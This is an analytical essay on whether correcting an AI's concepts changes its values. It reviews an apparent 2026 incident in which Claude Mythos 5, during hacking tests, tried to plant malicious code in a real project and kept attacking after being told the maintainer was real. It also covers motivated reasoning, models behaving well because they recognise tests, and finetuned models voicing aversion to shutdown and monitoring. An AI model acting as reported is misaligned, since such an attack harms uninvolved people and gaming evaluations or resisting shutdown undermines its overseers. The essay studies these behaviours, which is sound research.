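In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

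Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. This suggests an innocent explanation: it mistakenly believed the maintainer wasn't real and would have stopped if it had known otherwise, as Hume stopped wanting the fruit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

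With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs.

The simplest interpretation is that the model represented the maintainer as a real person but gave priority to finishing the task. The model usually obeyed an explicit order after ignoring facts about who would be hurt, which fits this interpretation. But the order was also harder to overlook than details scattered through a long summary.

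Alternatively, what the model says when asked may not be what guides it while it works, much as the monks who denied the self still feared losing it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question makes a model consider the maintainer, which it may not do otherwise.

The goal may also have distorted the belief. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it came from training that favoured completing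 tasks, though their evidence for that cause is indirect.

The replays were simulations, and a model that suspected this might have had less reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. They think the problem didn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

Most of the other models tested also attacked in some cases where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Later Anthropic models did better. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have behaved well because they were being tested.

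The experiment changed only the facts about one individual, while the concept "real person" stayed the same. But it does show that a model can answer a question about a fact correctly and still not act on that fact. Correcting a concept in an AI's world model might therefore also leave its conduct unchanged, even if the AI could explain the correction well.

### A coin that moved

Earlier experiments studied what a system does when two things that had always occurred together no longer do. *Model splintering* is the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's term for what happens when the world changes so much that old concepts no longer fit it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of an AI police officer that defines death as the heart stopping, and so would arrest surgeons for performing heart transplants.

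They call the remedy *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They treat brain death as the usual update of the old concept of death, but each rival definition preserves a different part of the old meaning.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" earned the same rewards. The researchers then put coins in random places.

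| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a human selected | 71.70% |

The standard agent often got the coin only because the coin was on its way. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. It seems to have learned to reach the right side of the level, but a program that moved right at random did nearly as well, so the agent may have had a habit of moving right and no goal.

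The last two agents used an algorithm that explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared these levels with the training levels and produced two reward functions that fitted the training rewards, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. One agent then maximised the average of the two. For the other agent, the algorithm showed a person a picture of success under each function, and the person chose the coin.

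The new levels helped the algorithm find the possible successors, and a human then selected one by preference. Nothing in the levels showed that the coin was what mattered. Armstrong and colleagues expected later agents to make the choice themselves, and left this to future papers. An agent could make that choice only with some further preference or assumption about what its designers wanted.

They also hoped the algorithm would scale up to fully solve the problem of goals that generalise wrongly. One game is little evidence for that, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes it harder for others to check.

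### Consent and transparency

Spizzirri (2026) has since raised the same concern in a more philosophical argument about language models. *The Specification Trap*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that AI will itself change the world in ways that split the concepts its makers used to state its values.

Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of users' lives, it learns to build emotional rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to help. Users then approve things they would have refused without that relationship. The assistant still has their explicit approval, but they may have been manipulated into giving it. Similarly, an assistant trained to be transparent may learn to give clear and convincing explanations that don't describe how it actually reached its answers.

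Spizzirri thinks that training on more human preferences won't solve this, because people will express those preferences in the old vocabulary. He also raises two older problems, Hume's gap between *is* and *ought* and the possibility that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. He concludes that any fixed statement of values will become inadequate as AI grows more capable, and that developers should build systems whose values can keep developing.

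His examples are plausible but hypothetical. He also says that the two kinds of transparency weren't distinct when developers first encoded the value. That seems wrong, since people have long known that a clear explanation can be false, and courts set aside gifts obtained through undue influence long before AI existed. The developers could have drawn these distinctions but had no practical need to, as was true of the owner of the gear before a mechanic offered her a copy.

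If Spizzirri is right, an AI's values should remain open to revision, but that doesn't determine how to revise them. An assistant that learned about both kinds of consent would still need a reason to care about freedom from manipulation, not just approval. Most people would give it that reason, because they wanted consent to protect people's choices.

### Steering one value and moving others

Even if developers know which value they want to change, they may not be able to change it without changing others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured this with 29,568 items, each combining a social situation, a value and an action that expresses or violates that value. They grouped 56 specific values into the ten broad ones in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as security, power and hedonism.

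They asked four language models to judge the actions, then steered the models towards or away from one value and asked again. Mostly they steered by putting a few examples in the prompt. They also finetuned one model, Qwen3-4B. For each situation they calculated how far the model's support for each value had shifted, and then how strongly the shifts in different values were correlated. Their summary measure is

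$$nVAT = \frac{\|R\|_F}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

Here *R* is the table of correlations, ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and |*V*| is the number of values (ten). A higher result means that the values move together more.

Similar changes in the target value could have different side effects. When Chen and Shen steered models away from power, that value changed by 0.11 in DeepSeek-V3.2, with a side-effect score of 0.09, and by 0.12 in GPT-4o-mini, with a side-effect score of 0.14. They conclude that steering often changes values together in a structured way that partly matches predictions from human psychology.

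But the connections in the prompting experiments look weak, with all the scores between 0.09 and 0.15. If *R* included each value's correlation with itself, no score could be below 1, so Chen and Shen apparently left those entries out. The typical correlation between two different values would then be about 0.03 to 0.05.

Stronger correlations would count against the idea that someone can replace one of a model's values without changing the others. They wouldn't show that a change in facts corrects a model's values, because no facts changed. Chen and Shen also say they measured judgements in particular situations, not lasting dispositions. A few examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, and if the model values anything for its own sake, those values are presumably stored in the weights.

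### An experiment on a value concept

Terminal values are hard to identify from behaviour, because many different values can produce the same choice. Mythos 5 may have stopped attacking after an explicit order because it valued obedience, or because the order changed what counted as completing the task. The CoinRun experiment comes closest to testing for terminal values, since it separated two goals that had always coincided during training, but the agent may have acted only from habit.

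No published experiment seems to have corrected a concept in which a model's values are stated, such as "person" or "suffering", and then measured the model's choices. In the closest experiment, summarised in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues finetuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a desire for lasting memory. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. The training text mentioned none of this. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two other models.

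One explanation is that the models came to believe they were conscious and applied their existing values to themselves. Another is that they were trained on many stories in which a conscious machine fears being switched off, and began to play that character. The experiment changed what the models said about who is conscious, but not their concepts of consciousness or suffering.

A better test would split a value concept without suggesting what to do about it. Suppose researchers invent two species of farmed sea snail, one grey and one red, and train a model on documents reporting a discovery about them. When injured, grey snails have the sensation of pain without the unpleasantness, and red snails have the unpleasantness without the sensation. The documents never mention how anyone treats the snails or should treat them. The model then manages a simulated farm with too little anaesthetic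 for both species. The researchers would need several comparisons:

| Version of the training | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Both species feel ordinary pain | How the model chooses when the concept is intact |
| Surprising discoveries about the snails' shells | Whether training on snails changes choices by itself |
| Red and grey exchange roles | Whether the model simply favours one colour |
| The model learns about grey snails first, or red snails first | Whether the order of discovery matters, as it did for Edwin |

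Before measuring any choices, the researchers should check that the model applies the discovery to related questions and defends it when challenged. Invented species would help, because the model would have few existing beliefs about them. The researchers should also measure both what the model says and what it does on the farm, since these can differ widely, as they did with Mythos 5.

If every model gave the anaesthetic to the red snails, the facts about the snails might have determined that choice. The models might also have chosen this way because they learned from human writing, and most people object to pain because it is unpleasant. To separate these explanations, the researchers could train copies of one model to avoid causing pain for different reasons, one because pain is unpleasant and another because it is wrong to interfere with an animal's senses. If the copies then learned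 the same facts about the snails but protected different species, the facts would not have determined the choice.

Even this wouldn't show that a model cared about snails for their own sake. It might protect them because it expected its trainers to approve. The researchers could make giving anaesthetic interfere with the model's assigned task, and give the model good evidence that nobody would ever check the snails. If it still gave the snails anaesthetic, that would be better evidence that it cared about them for their own sake, unless it suspected a test.
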